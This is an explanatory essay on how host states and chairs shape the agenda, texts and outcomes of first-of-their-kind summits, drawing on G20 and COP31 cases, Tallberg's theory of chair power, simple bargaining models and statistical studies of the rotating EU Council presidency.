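# How host states shape the agenda and outcomes of first-of-their-kind international summits

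## What a summit host controls and what makes a first summit different

A summit is a meeting at which heads of state or government, or sometimes their ministers, negotiate in person. Some summits belong to a series with established practices. The G7 is a yearly meeting of seven rich democracies, and the G20 adds large emerging economies such as China, India and Brazil. The UN climate conferences, called COPs (Conferences of the Parties), are yearly meetings of the states that joined the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC). Other summits are the first on their subject. The government that calls one chooses the guests and the title, and its officials usually write the first draft of whatever the meeting will announce.

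The host is the state that convenes a summit, provides the venue and sends the invitations. The chair, or presidency, is the state or person that runs the negotiation. People tend to use the words interchangeably because one government usually does both jobs, but sometimes the host and chair are different. A first summit is the first meeting of leaders or ministers on a subject or in a format, with no inherited members, agenda or rules.

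### From the invitation to the handover

Any government can convene a first summit without asking permission, although it needs guests who will come. In an established series, the right to convene rotates. According to the G20's website, its 19 member countries are divided into five groups (the European Union and the African Union are also members but belong to no group). The presidency moves to a different group each year, and the countries in that group have an equal claim to it. Members can still compete for the same year. Chin and Dobson recount in *China's Presidency of the G20 Hangzhou* that China won the right to host the 2016 summit over a rival bid from Tokyo.

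A host can also have very wide discretion over the guest list. G20 hosts have always chosen some guests of their own. Germany's 2017 list, given in full in G20 Germany's *Group of Twenty*, included Guinea, Senegal and Viet Nam because each then chaired a regional body, along with Norway, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain. The United States, host for 2026, went much further. It left out South Africa, a founding member, and added Poland for the leaders' meeting due in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). Fitzgerald and Massoud (2026), in *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit*, reported on 3 December that the big international organisations were also left out. The IMF and the World Bank normally take part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G20 Do?*.

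South Africa's envoy, Anil Sooklal, argued that no single country has the right to change the G20's makeup, and other members also disagreed with the US decision to exclude South Africa, according to ANI's *South Africa Envoy Criticizes US Over G20 Exclusion* (2026). But the G20 has no charter or permanent staff to which an excluded member could appeal, so South Africa could only wait for the next host, the United Kingdom. By late October its ambassador in Washington was describing talks already under way with the UK, as Daily Maverick's *SA Has Moved On From Trump's G20 Summit Snub* (2026) reported.

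The host of a climate conference cannot choose who attends. Every state that joined the UN climate convention may attend, and under the draft rules in UNFCCC's *Adoption of the Rules of Procedure* (1996), a qualified organisation may observe unless a third of the states present object.

The host also chooses the summit's title and themes. Diplomats and scholars use the term "framing" for deciding what the subject is about, which shows in the title, the themes and the opening papers. A G20 host does most of this alone, at least at the start. Secretary of State Rubio (2025) set out an American plan with three themes and four working groups in *America Welcomes a New G20*. South Africa's presidency, the year before the American one, had listed 13 working groups, not counting those under the finance ministries.

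Chin and Dobson stress that every G20 host inherits commitments from earlier summits. Mexico, the 2012 host, wanted to shorten the long list France had left it and make room for its own interests, such as action against organised crime, but it carried most of the list forward. The host of a climate summit has even less control over the agenda. The climate convention's secretariat drafts the provisional agenda in agreement with the President, must include anything left unfinished the year before and anything a member state proposes in time, and sends it out at least six weeks ahead. The conference must then adopt it, and a single objection can delay its adoption.

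Before the leaders arrive, officials called sherpas hold months of preparatory talks on their behalf. *The G20*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), describes sherpas as personal emissaries. The host's sherpa calls and chairs the meetings and decides what to discuss first. The other sherpas answer to their own leaders and can refuse any particular line.

Hosts and chairs also draft the text. The G20 has no secretariat of its own, so the country in the chair sets up a temporary one for its term, according to GPFI, the G20's partnership on access to financial services. The host's civil servants therefore handle the drafts. At climate talks, the people chairing each group produce the drafts, with square brackets around disputed words. UNFCCC (2025) explains in a guide for these presiding officers that a chair facing deadlock may write a compromise text without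 asking anyone first. If any state objects to considering it, the chair has to withdraw it.

During the meeting, the chair opens and closes sessions, gives speakers the floor and rules on procedure. In the G7 and G20, custom governs how the chair does this. At a climate conference, a delegation may appeal a ruling, and a majority may overturn it. This is one of the very few matters on which these conferences can vote.

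A summit usually produces a declaration, a text that participating states endorse and that normally has no legal force. Adopting one generally requires consensus, which means that no participant formally objects. Consensus is a weaker condition than unanimity because a state can dislike much of the text and still not object. In deciding whether to object, a state compares the draft with its fallback, the position it is left with if the meeting agrees on no new text. If consensus fails, the chair can issue a chair's summary, an account of the meeting that needs no one else's agreement and does not commit anyone else.

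The host's last task is to hand over to the next host. Many summit series use a troika, in which the previous, current and next hosts work together for continuity, but handovers do not always go smoothly. Chin and Dobson report that British officials preparing the second G20 leaders' summit, in London in April 2009, struggled to work out how to follow up what leaders had promised in Washington the previous November, partly because the American presidency changed hands in between.

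### Host and chair at COP31

The UN climate talks distinguish between hosting a conference and presiding over it. The host government supplies the premises, translation and much of the security, according to UNFCCC's *How COPs are organized*, while the COP President applies the rules and looks for consensus. One country usually does both, but Fiji presided over the 2017 conference in Bonn, and Chile kept the presidency in 2019 when the conference moved to Madrid.

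The President may not exercise a state's rights while presiding, so the presiding country has to name someone else to speak for it. Apolitical's *COP Presidency Toolkit*, a handbook for governments taking on the job, calls this dual role politically sensitive and warns that blurring the two roles damages trust.

COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, divided the work in a way nobody had tried before. A regional group that includes Western Europe, Australia and Türkiye was due to host and had to agree unanimously on the country. By one count, 23 of its 28 members backed Australia, according to Global Observatory's *Whose COP Is It Anyway?*, but Türkiye would not step aside. Without agreement, the conference would have gone by default to Bonn, where the secretariat is based, an outcome most states wanted to avoid.

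Türkiye and Australia agreed in November 2025 to divide the running of COP31, and UNFCCC's *Türkiye-Australia Partnership Modalities* (2025) sets out the terms. Türkiye got the venue, the leaders' meeting, the formal office of COP31 President and the "action agenda", which covers voluntary initiatives outside the negotiated texts. Australia got a new post, President of Negotiations, with "exclusive authority in relation to the negotiations". That meant convening consultations throughout the year, choosing the ministers who would lead talks on each topic, and producing the draft texts. Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, took the post, according to the Australian Prime Minister's *COP to be hosted by Türkiye with Australia leading negotiations*.

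So Türkiye was the host and, formally, also the chair, but it had delegated most of what makes a chair influential. At the closing session Türkiye's Murat Kurum presided and brought down the gavel on each decision, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. The agreement contained no tie-breaker. If the two countries differed, they were to go on consulting until both were satisfied. Global Observatory raised a second gap: Türkiye's presidency runs on for some 50 weeks after the conference, and nobody had settled what Australia would do in that time. (The conference rejected the pact that the joint presidency proposed, though it adopted many other items, Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reported.)

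### What a first summit lacks

The G7, the G20 and the climate conferences differ a good deal in how much they fix in advance.

| | G7 | G20 | UN climate conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is a member | Seven countries, with the EU taking part | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Every state that has joined the convention, and the EU |
| Who picks the host | Fixed rotation among the seven | Rotation among five groups of countries; the group whose turn it is settles on one | Rotation among five UN regional groups; the conference accepts the offer; Bonn by default |
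| How texts pass | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus, because states never agreed on a voting rule |
| Who keeps the files | Each presidency in turn | Each presidency in turn, through a temporary secretariat | A permanent secretariat in Bonn |

A first summit has no existing arrangements, so the host has to make them. Nobody has a right to attend, so the host determines the membership by choosing whom to invite. The agenda carries over no unfinished business. There is no secretariat, so the host's own civil servants keep the records and tell the host when a step is irregular. There is also no agreed next host, so unless a government volunteers, nobody is responsible for raising the commitments again.

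All this gives the host a freedom that Mexico did not have in 2012, and it gives the guests some freedom too. A state that stays away from a first summit gives up no seat and is left in the same position as before the invitation. Unfinished items in climate negotiations go automatically onto the next year's agenda, but if a first summit fails, there may not be another.

Few first summits start from nothing, though. When G20 leaders first met in 2008, they took over the membership of a forum that finance ministers had used since 1999. The first climate conference, in Berlin in 1995, already had a treaty and draft rules based largely on those of an earlier convention on hazardous waste. States accepted nearly all of the rules but could not agree on the one about voting. They applied the rest provisionally, as every conference since has done, which is why climate decisions still need consensus.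 Chatterjee and Kung report that the question of how the conferences should take decisions was still unresolved at COP31.

The AI summit series is a recent set of meetings that began with a first summit. Advanced AI, or frontier AI, a term that recurs in discussion of them, means AI systems as capable as, or more capable than, the strongest now in use. The meetings so far are:

- AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, United Kingdom, 1–2 November 2023
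- AI Seoul Summit, Seoul, South Korea, 21–22 May 2024
- AI Action Summit, Paris, France, 10–11 February 2025
- AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, India, February 2026

Geneva is due to host the next one in 2027.

### Agenda, text and conduct

A host may influence what a summit discusses, what its text contains and what states do afterwards. Its influence on the discussion is so visible that people can easily assume it also shaped the text or what states did later.

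When Mexico hosted the G20, its government got "inclusive green growth" onto the agenda and into the leaders' text. But on Chin and Dobson's account, the leaders endorsed a voluntary toolkit for green growth and a platform for dialogue about investment, without concrete commitments. Mexico succeeded in shaping the agenda and the wording, but it is hard to name anything that another government had to do as a result.

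A host can put a subject on the agenda largely by itself, but a text is agreed only if nobody in the room objects, and discussing a subject gives its opponents an occasion to object. A host can improve its chances of agreement by asking for less, so an agreed text may be a sign of skill or merely of a draft that required nothing of anyone. Apolitical, in its advice to climate presidencies, writes that the presidency "does not decide outcomes".

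A host has even less control over what governments do after the summit. G20 agreements do not have the force of international law, and carrying them out depends on each government's will, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. The host's presidency may also end before commitments fall due. At Brisbane in 2014, G20 leaders promised measures to raise their combined output by an extra 2.1 percent by 2018. That was four presidencies later, when Australia could no longer use the chair to press them.

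Researchers need different measures for a host's influence on a summit's agenda, its text and states' later conduct. For the agenda, they can compare one host's themes with the next host's, and for the text, they can compare early drafts with the final version. For conduct, they often use a compliance score, which rates how far a state did what a summit text promised, usually from −1 to +1. A high score does not show that the host changed what states did, because governments often promise what they already intend to do. Researchers have to assess durability separately, by checking whether later texts repeat a commitment, an institution carries it on, or states keep acting on it after the host's turn ends. A promise that states keep for a year may disappear from every later text, and a weakly kept one may last for decades because an office has to report on it.

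## The theory of why chairs have power and what limits it

Governments guard their right to decide for themselves, yet in almost every international negotiation they let one participant chair the meeting. In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006), the Swedish political scientist Jonas Tallberg argues that states give the chair powers to solve the problems that arise when nobody leads the talks, and that the chair can then use those powers for its own ends.

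Tallberg mostly had standing bodies in mind, above all the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet and the presidency passes to another member state every six months. No group of states has given the host of a first summit its job, so the theory needs some adjustment to fit that case.

### What goes wrong without a chair

Tallberg describes three kinds of failure. In agenda failure, talks make no progress because the agenda is overcrowded, too thin or always changing. Delegations may spend much of their time arguing about what to discuss and in what order. A group that decides by voting can also move from option to option without settling on one. Suppose France ranks three options A, B, C, while Japan ranks them B, C, A and Brazil ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever option the group adopts, a majority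 prefers another. Summits seldom vote, so overcrowding is the likelier problem for them.

In negotiation failure, states miss a deal that all of them would have accepted. A state has good reasons to hide its real limits, since others will push it to any limit it admits to, and a concession buys more in return if it looks painful. Suppose one state needs its neighbour to cut pollution by at least 15 percent and asks for 25. The neighbour could live with 20 percent and offers 10. Any figure from 15 to 20 would suit both, but their announced positions do not overlap, and they may go home with nothing. This gets harder to avoid as the number of states grows. (Talks also fail because no acceptable deal exists, and a chair cannot help with that.)

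A group of states needs someone to speak for it to non-members, applicants and other organisations. Representation failure occurs when the members have not agreed who that is, and cooperation suffers. This matters a great deal to the EU, which bargains with other countries as a bloc. It probably matters less at a summit, although the host speaks for the meeting to the press and to governments that stayed away.

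States respond by giving the chair three tasks. As agenda manager, the chair settles the order, timing and format of the talks and keeps the list of items short enough to get through. As broker, it learns each state's real limits in private and writes a single compromise text to replace the competing drafts. As representative, it speaks for the group and sometimes bargains for it. States seldom write the broker's role into formal rules, so it depends on a shared habit of confiding in the chair.

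### What the chair gains

These tasks give the chair two resources, private information and control of procedure. After a round of confidential meetings, it knows best how much each state will concede. It also becomes expert in the subject and the rules, usually with help from a permanent secretariat. A first summit has no such body, so guests have no neutral source of advice and the host's advantage is probably larger.

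Besides running each session, the chair has the main say over how often states meet, whether they talk in plenary or in small groups, and whether they work from several drafts or one.

*The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz 2006) shows that the order of business alone can change an outcome. In a simple case, two states must agree unanimously on either a strict or a mild proposal. Both prefer either text to nothing, but they disagree about which is better. If the strict text comes up first, the state that prefers the mild one vetoes it, knowing that the other will then accept the mild text to avoid leaving with nothing. If the mild text comes up first, the other state vetoes it for the same reason, and the strict text passes. So whichever proposal comes last wins. Diplomats can usually bring a rejected draft back, which must weaken the effect in real talks,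 but a chair who controls the timetable can leave no time for that.

Tallberg assumes that chairs are opportunists, based on theories of delegation, which hold that anyone who acts on another's behalf also has their own interests. A chair who manages the agenda has to put some issues ahead of others. When brokering a deal, a chair who knows everybody's limits can choose which of several workable compromises to propose. When representing the group, a chair can strike bargains with outsiders that the group would not have chosen.

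A chair can affect the outcome in two ways. It makes agreement easier, so that states do not miss gains they could share, and it shifts the agreement towards its own preferences. Economists call an outcome Pareto-efficient when no alternative would make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off, and there are usually many such outcomes. In Tallberg's simplified picture, the chair first helps the group reach this range of outcomes and then steers it to the one the chair likes best.

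Tallberg does not claim that talks need a chair to succeed, or that chairs always get their way. Most earlier writers on the EU presidency doubted that it had much influence. *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union* (Tallberg, 2006) quotes Jean-Louis Dewost, a former head of the Council's legal service, who called the presidency a responsibility without power. The sceptics argued that the presidency had no formal right to propose laws, inherited a full agenda, and had to meet everybody's expectation that it be neutral. Tallberg tested his theory against these doubts in six EU negotiations, and other researchers have since tested it statistically.

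### Limits in the rules

A chair's power to tilt the result depends on the rules it works under, and Tallberg puts most weight on the decision rule. Under consensus, every state must accept the text, so fewer texts can pass and the chair has fewer to choose from. Under majority voting, the chair needs only enough supporters, and states with extreme positions must compromise or be outvoted.

Tallberg (2002) points out in *The Power of the Chair in International Bargaining* that the chair's own preferences also matter. A chair whose preferences lie near the middle of the group can fairly easily reach a result it likes. A majority can outvote a chair with extreme preferences, but under consensus that chair can at least veto anything that leaves it worse off.

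Consensus is the norm in international politics. Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of environmental agreements in which unanimity or consensus made up 79 percent of the decision rules states followed in practice, but only 47 percent of the written rules. Blavoukos and Bourantonis argue in *Chairs as policy entrepreneurs in multilateral negotiations* (2010) that unanimity and consensus constrain a chair equally, because both require every party to go along.

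A chair's power also depends on who may submit proposals. If one body has the sole right to do so, as the European Commission does for most EU laws, the chair must persuade that body to adopt its ideas. If every state may submit proposals, a government in the chair can submit its own, and the many drafts from other states give the group a reason to ask the chair for a single text. A chair with the sole right to propose would have the most power. The host of a first summit comes close to this position because there are no rules under which a guest could submit a rival draft.

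Finally, Tallberg compares three ways of filling the chair:

- Where the chair rotates, states tolerate some self-interest because each will have its turn, and the turn is short. The cost is that every new chair may drop what the last one was doing.
- Where states elect one of their number, they worry more about control. They tend to choose a state with moderate or weak wishes on the subject, and they may add time limits or co-chairs who watch one another.
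- Where an international official presides, no government benefits systematically, but officials usually want more cooperation and so tend to favour the most ambitious states.

Rotating the chair works through what Tallberg calls diffuse reciprocity, in which members return favours to the group over time without keeping count. Somebody has to enforce this understanding. In *Taming of the shrews?*, Kleine and Schramm (2025) find that governments in the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet, do so by forming a united front against a member that breaks it. Guests at a first summit have no rota, so they cannot count on a turn as host. Their main means of control are to stay away or to refuse the text.

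Formal rules do not fully explain a chair's influence. *The Chair in the UN Context* (Blavoukos and Bourantonis, 2005), a study of chairs at the United Nations, also found that this influence depended on whether powerful states backed the chair's initiatives. A rich or well-connected host may have more support from other states, which is easy to mistake for the power of the chair.

States may also tolerate some uses of the chair more than others. Häge (2019), in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union*, separates the presidency's power over scheduling from its power over proposals. Letting a presidency give more time to its favourite subjects does the other members little harm, and they all gain from orderly meetings. Its control of the negotiating text biases outcomes, which harms the others directly and brings them few benefits. Both powers rest largely on informal practice,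 and members can override them by insisting on the formal rules. They have much more reason to do so over a text than over a timetable.

### Legitimacy and the norm of neutrality

Tallberg sets out a rival explanation from the sociological study of institutions. In this view, officeholders mainly try to do what is appropriate to their office, and consider their own gain second. States would then appoint chairs because that is the accepted way to hold a meeting, even if another arrangement would work better. New bodies would copy the arrangements of respected older ones.

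According to one theory, a chair has influence because others see its position as legitimate and find its arguments persuasive. The main constraint is the norm of neutrality, the shared expectation that a chair will not favour itself or anyone else. A chair that openly breaks this norm loses the others' trust and with it most of its influence, whatever the formal rules permit.

| | Tallberg's theory | The legitimacy account |
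|---|---|---|
| Why states have chairs | To solve practical problems in bargaining | Because a chair is the accepted form |
| Where influence comes from | Private information and control of procedure | Legitimacy and persuasive argument |
| What restrains the chair | Formal rules and calculations of cost | Norms of proper behaviour |
| How a chair will act | Seeks its own advantage within the rules | Tries to be neutral |

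The two accounts are hard to tell apart in practice because both can explain a neutral chair. In Tallberg's 2002 paper, a self-interested chair also respects norms, since breaking them may bring reprisals now and a bad reputation later. Verhoeff and Niemann (2011) draw the same distinction for governments that hold the EU presidency, which may comply because they have weighed the consequences or because they take impartiality for granted. Evidence on how chairs behave when they have little to lose would help separate the two accounts. If calculation explains neutrality, a government that never expects to deal with the same group again should be more partisan than one in a standing body, whereas the two should behave alike if the norm itself explains it. First summits are not a clean test, because their hosts will meet most of their guests again elsewhere.

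Tallberg also describes a norm of efficiency, by which a chair should use every means to get a deal. This can conflict with neutrality when a deal requires a coalition that favours some states over others, and the chair must then break one norm to follow the other. The conflict gives the chair some freedom, since it can defend either choice. Participants seem more tolerant of bias on a single policy than on the rules of the institution, and more tolerant when agreement is urgent.

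In *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, Walker and Biedenkopf (2020) raise what seems to me the more serious difficulty for Tallberg's theory. Chairs of global negotiations have very similar formal powers, which cover only procedure. A chair needs the parties' consent to propose compromises or hold closed meetings. The parties give it to some chairs, as they did at the 2015 climate conference, and refuse it to others, as they did in 2009. Walker and Biedenkopf explain the difference by trust. The parties must believe that the chair is competent, sticks to principles they accept, and wishes them well. Tallberg treats private information as part of the office, but on this account it depends partly on the chair's conduct, because states confide only in a chair they trust.

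Still, the accounts fit together fairly well. Information and procedure explain what a chair could do, and trust explains how much of it the other participants will allow. Tallberg's account is more useful for predicting the effects of different rules, as a small example shows.

### Five states and one text

Suppose five states are negotiating a declaration, and its possible texts range in strictness from 0 to 10. The states prefer texts at 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. If they don't agree on a text, the outcome counts as 0. Each state accepts any text that is at least as close to its preferred one as 0 is. The state at 3 therefore accepts anything up to 6, which is as far from 3 as 0 is. The other four accept any text on the scale.

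Suppose the state at 8 is the host and can make one final offer. Under consensus, the best it can get is 6, because the state at 3 would object to anything stricter. If the host leaves that state out, it can get 8, which the other four all accept. It can also get 8 by majority vote with all five present, since four of them prefer 8 to no text.

Now suppose the chair passes to the state at 3. Its power depends on what happens if the new talks fail. If failure would leave the group with no text, the host gets 3, because all five states prefer a text at 3 to nothing. But if the old text at 6 stays in force until everybody agrees to replace it, the host cannot change it, because the states at 6, 8 and 10 would object to anything weaker. A host that wanted a stricter text would also fail, because the states at 3, 5 and 6 would object.

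| Host wants | Who must accept | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | All five | No text (0) | 6 |
| 8 | Four (the state at 3 is not invited) | No text (0) | 8 |
| 8 | Any three of the five | No text (0) | 8 |
| 3 | All five | No text (0) | 3 |
| 3 | All five | Old text (6) | 6 |

If there is no text unless all five states agree, the efficient outcomes run from 3 to 6. Below 3, all five would prefer something stricter, and above 6 the state at 3 would prefer no text. The chair helps the group reach that range and chooses the point within it. In this example, changing the host moves the text by at most three points. Political scientists often cite the "law of the least ambitious program", the Norwegian scholar Arild Underdal's idea that the least enthusiastic party limits what a group can agree. Here that party is the state at 3, which sets the upper limit of 6.

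Unlike in the example, real texts vary in more than strictness, states do not know each other's limits exactly, and few hosts can make a truly final offer. Hovi and Sprinz warn that when all parties prefer several texts to the fallback, the result depends on who can make a final offer, and the parties may fail to agree on any text.

In *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf points out that the result of failing to agree changes once a joint system exists. When states first set up the system, failure to agree leaves each free to act alone. Once it is running and members cannot easily leave, failure to agree leaves the existing policy in place. Hovi and Sprinz add that this change shifts the final say from the least enthusiastic state to the most enthusiastic one. Under the treaty on trade in endangered species, for example, it takes two-thirds of the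 votes to ban trade in a species and two-thirds to lift the ban, so just over a third of the votes can keep a ban in place.

Treaties tend to last, while commitments made at a series of non-binding summits tend to change from one meeting to the next. A summit declaration stays on the record, but the next meeting doesn't have to start from it, so a new host can write a text that leaves out what it dislikes. Guests who preferred the old text may still accept the new one because otherwise the meeting ends without an agreement. They could insist that the new text reaffirm the old one, which would make the old text the fallback by custom. That is easier in a long-established series with the same members each year than after a single summit.

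Agreements that last are not always good. Scharpf's main example was the European Community's agricultural policy, which took up about 65 percent of the Community's spending by 1984 and which critics called wasteful and ineffective. It survived because changing it required unanimity. Treaties last only as long as states expect leaving to hurt them.

### Starting with the willing

Leaving out the state at 3 gave the host a stricter text, which raises the question of whether to begin with everybody. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom wrote that scholars had studied why states want multilateral cooperation but knew much less about how groups admit members, including the order and speed of admission. They argued that the order of entry can ease the often assumed trade-off between a group's breadth and its depth, meaning how much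 it asks of its members. If the states keenest on cooperation start alone and admit others over time, the group may end up deeper than if everybody had negotiated together at the start.

The five-state example can illustrate the idea, though the numbers are not theirs. Suppose the states at 8 and 10 begin alone, settle on 8, and then offer the others membership on those terms. The states at 6 and 5 join because they prefer 8 to staying outside with nothing. The state at 3 refuses, but it would accept if its preferred level rose to 4, perhaps after seeing that the arrangement works. The group would then have five members and a text at 8, whereas negotiating with everyone at once would have produced 6.

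This works only if the early text is the fallback and changing it requires consensus. If three votes out of five were enough, the three newcomers could lower the text to 4 once they had all joined. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument therefore suits treaty organisations better than summits. The European Union, which began with six countries and requires new members to adopt existing EU law, is the familiar example of this kind of growth.

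The main objection is that the states left out may reject the result. The example assumes that latecomers compare the text only with having no text, but real governments often mind that others wrote it. On the legitimacy account, a state may refuse terms it would have accepted had it helped to write them, and it may set up a rival forum with like-minded states. I think this objection is strong where the excluded states cause the problem. Four states at 8 achieve little if the fifth produces most of the pollution. The objection is weaker where the founders can get most of the benefit by themselves, and their success may attract the others.

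The choice for a first host therefore depends partly on which states it judges it cannot do without. Underdal later limited the law of the least ambitious program so that only states indispensable to an agreement have an effective veto. Identifying these states in advance can be difficult. Hovi and Sprinz note that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, came into force even though the United States had repudiated it.

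### Four predictions

The following predictions about first summits are inferences from the theory, the five-state example and the argument about starting small. Tallberg and the other scholars discussed here did not make them.

1. A host has most influence over the guest list and the framing, less over the agreed text, and least over what states do afterwards. Each step depends more on other governments' choices than the one before. It would count against this prediction if hosts regularly got texts that their guests had clearly opposed, or if guests changed their policies more than they changed the draft.

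2. If a host makes a text without the states whose cooperation it needs, those states will refuse it or leave it unsigned. This applies to states that the host did not invite and also to guests whose limits it misjudged or ignored. Leaving out a state whose cooperation the text does not need should do little harm.

3. Where a series has no fixed members and no secretariat, the next host resets the agenda. It compares its draft with no text, and it has no permanent staff to remind it of what the last meeting promised. A host that wanted much the same things as its predecessor would keep the agenda anyway, so the informative cases are those in which the two hosts disagree.

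4. Commitments last when a standing body carries them or when the parties have their own interest in keeping them. A standing body can make the old commitment the starting point for every later discussion, as a treaty does. Self-interest can keep a promise alive without any institution, but then the summit may deserve little of the credit.

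## Statistical studies of rotating chairs

A first summit happens once, and its host volunteers, usually on a subject where it already expects some support. If the meeting produces what the host wanted, it is hard to tell whether chairing made any difference. Chairs that rotate on a fixed schedule provide much better evidence. Denmark takes over the presidency of the EU Council when its turn comes, whether or not Europe is in crisis or Danish ideas are popular that year. If attention to a subject jumps when Denmark's presidency begins and drops when it ends, the change of chair is the most likely reason.

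The schedule doesn't solve everything, because others can plan around it. Vaznonytė reports in *Entrepreneurs of Compromise* (2022) that Van Gruisen and Crombez found that the European Commission tends to put forward proposals when the presiding state's priorities are close to its own. A state also can't choose when it presides, but it can choose which business to finish during its term. That choice matters a great deal when studying whose wishes end up in the law, though little when studying how the Council spends its time.

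### Scheduling power and proposal power

A chair's scheduling power is its control over which subjects get meetings, when, and for how long. Its proposal power is its control over the wording of compromises. Häge points out in *The Presidency of the Council of the European Union* that the Council's handbook for presidencies treats these powers differently. The handbook tells the chair not to favour its own preferences in a negotiation, but accepts that each presidency will set political priorities for its six months.

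Other members tolerate bias in the timetable more readily than bias in the text, partly because a chair that dislikes an item can delay it by six months at most.

A chair can also use its scheduling power to affect a text. States had informally agreed to a law on scrapped cars under the previous chair, but in 1999 the German presidency postponed its formal adoption and used the time to look for allies to help block it.

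### Who decides what the Council spends time on

Häge (2017), in *The scheduling power of the EU Council Presidency*, measured attention by meeting time. Most of the detailed work on EU laws happens in working parties, which are committees of national officials. From nearly 79,000 entries in the Council's meeting records, Häge worked out what share of working-party time each of 17 policy areas received in each month from 1995 to 2014, leaving out August. After removing slow trends, Häge split each area's monthly share into four parts:

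share of meeting time = long-run average + presidency effect + calendar-month effect + remainder

The presidency effect has one value for each presidency, and the calendar-month effect has one value for each month of the year. Dividing the variance of the presidency effect by the total variance gives the share of the variation associated with the presidency. If presidencies only reacted to events, this share should be close to zero.

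The figure was 37 percent for research, 29 percent each for telecommunications and development, and 28 percent for fisheries. Most other areas were above 10 percent. A typical presidency raised or lowered research's share of meeting time by about 31 percent of its average. If research normally took 2 percent of all meeting time, that would be a change of about 0.6 of a percentage point, so the shifts are real but modest.

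The figure for the environment was zero. Häge attributes this to the fact that a single working party handles nearly all internal environmental business and meets every week by convention, which leaves the chair little to change. But an earlier study by Andreas Warntjen, covering 1984 to 2003, found that governments whose parties stressed the environment in their election manifestos adopted a larger share of pending environmental proposals while they presided. The two results are compatible if the chair cannot change how long the group meets but can change which files it finishes.

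Häge calls the 2017 design a "hoop test". Finding no effect anywhere would have refuted the idea of scheduling power, but finding one supports it only weakly, because Häge had no direct measure of what each presidency wanted. A crisis that happened to last from January to June would look like a presidency effect.

Vaznonytė (2018), in *Many Policies, Little Time*, came closer to measuring what presidencies wanted by coding the published programmes of 40 presidencies from 1997 to 2017, sentence by sentence, into policy topics. On average, about 29 percent of a programme would have to move to other topics to match the next presidency's. Using the same data in *The rotating Presidency of the Council of the EU* (2020), Vaznonytė found that the best predictor of a programme's emphasis on a subject was how much the government cared about it.

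This period includes the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in 2009 and gave the meetings of EU leaders and of foreign ministers their own long-term chairs. From 2006, each group of three successive presidencies also had to agree on a common 18-month programme. After these changes, sudden jumps in attention to a single topic became rarer, although successive programmes still differed by about 30 percent. Vaznonytė concludes that the presidency can still stress some issues and sideline others but has almost lost the ability to introduce new ones.

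A programme is only a plan, one person did all the coding, and events must explain some of the difference between programmes. Still, the plans seem to have consequences. Cross and Vaznonytė (2020), in *Can we do what we say we will do*, found that laws passed faster in areas the presidency had stressed, if the country holding it also had an effective government.

The closest comparison to a summit in these studies is the European Council, where national leaders meet and which the rotating presidency chaired before the Lisbon Treaty. Alexandrova and Timmermans compared its conclusions with the annual government speeches of five member states, according to the Comparative Agendas Project. Häge quotes their finding that holding the presidency made no overall difference to the leaders' agenda. Leaders have much less time than working parties, and urgent events probably fill most of it. The evidence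 that the chair can influence the agenda is therefore good for routine meetings of officials but weak for meetings of leaders.

### Whose wishes end up in the text

Most studies of proposal power use one data set, Decision-making in the European Union, which covers 66 proposals pending around 1999 and 2000. For each disputed issue, it uses expert judgments to place every member state, the Commission, the European Parliament, the existing law and the final outcome on a scale from 0 to 100.

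Robert Thomson's *The Council Presidency in the European Union* (2008) measured how far each state's position was from the outcome. Outcomes were closer to the position of the state that was presiding when the law was adopted, though the result was significant only at the 10 percent level. *The Power of the Presidency in EU Council Decision-making* (Schalk, Torenvlied and colleagues, 2007) predicted each outcome from states' positions, votes and interest in the issue. Giving the presidency extra weight improved the prediction, but only in the final stages.

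Warntjen (2008), in *The Council Presidency*, objected that distances on different issues are not comparable. In one education law, the scale on one issue ran from no money to €2.5 billion, while the scale on another ran from the phrase "European Dimension of Education" to "European Education Area". Averaging the two is a bit like averaging profits in different currencies without converting them. Warntjen therefore used a yes-or-no measure of whether each state did better than a bargaining model predicted on each of 94 issues, which gave 1,381 observations.

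Two models supplied the predictions:

- The compromise model takes the average of all positions, weighted by each state's voting power and by how much it cares. If a state at 20 has twice the weight of a state at 80, and there are no others, the prediction is 40.
- The pivot model assumes harder bargaining. Suppose a law needs five votes out of seven and everyone wants something stricter than the existing law. The outcome is then the position of the third least ambitious state, because the four more ambitious ones need its vote and it can hold out for exactly what it wants.

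The table gives the estimated chance, in percent, that a state beat the prediction.

| Model and Commission's position | Not presiding | Presiding when the law was signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot model, Commission not on the state's side | 14.5 | 30.8 |
| Pivot model, Commission on its side | 32.4 | 55.7 |
| Compromise model, Commission not on its side | 28.2 | 43.7 |
| Compromise model, Commission on its side | 49.9 | 66.3 |

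Presiding at the end raised a state's chances by between 15 and 23 percentage points. (The article prints the largest difference as 13.3, but 55.7 minus 32.4 is 23.3.) When the Commission was not on the state's side, presiding helped nearly as much as gaining its support. Presiding when the Commission introduced the proposal or when ministers first reached political agreement had no reliable benefit.

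This pattern is odd if the benefit comes from drafting, since a presidency drafts compromises throughout the talks. Warntjen suggests that it comes from private information and time pressure at the end, but admits that the presidency may influence when a decision is taken rather than what it contains. Häge makes the same criticism of all the studies that use this data set. A state that hurries through the laws it likes and leaves the others to its successor would get the same results without changing their content. Britain, for example, stalled the EU's working time directive, which it opposed, when it held the presidency in 1992.

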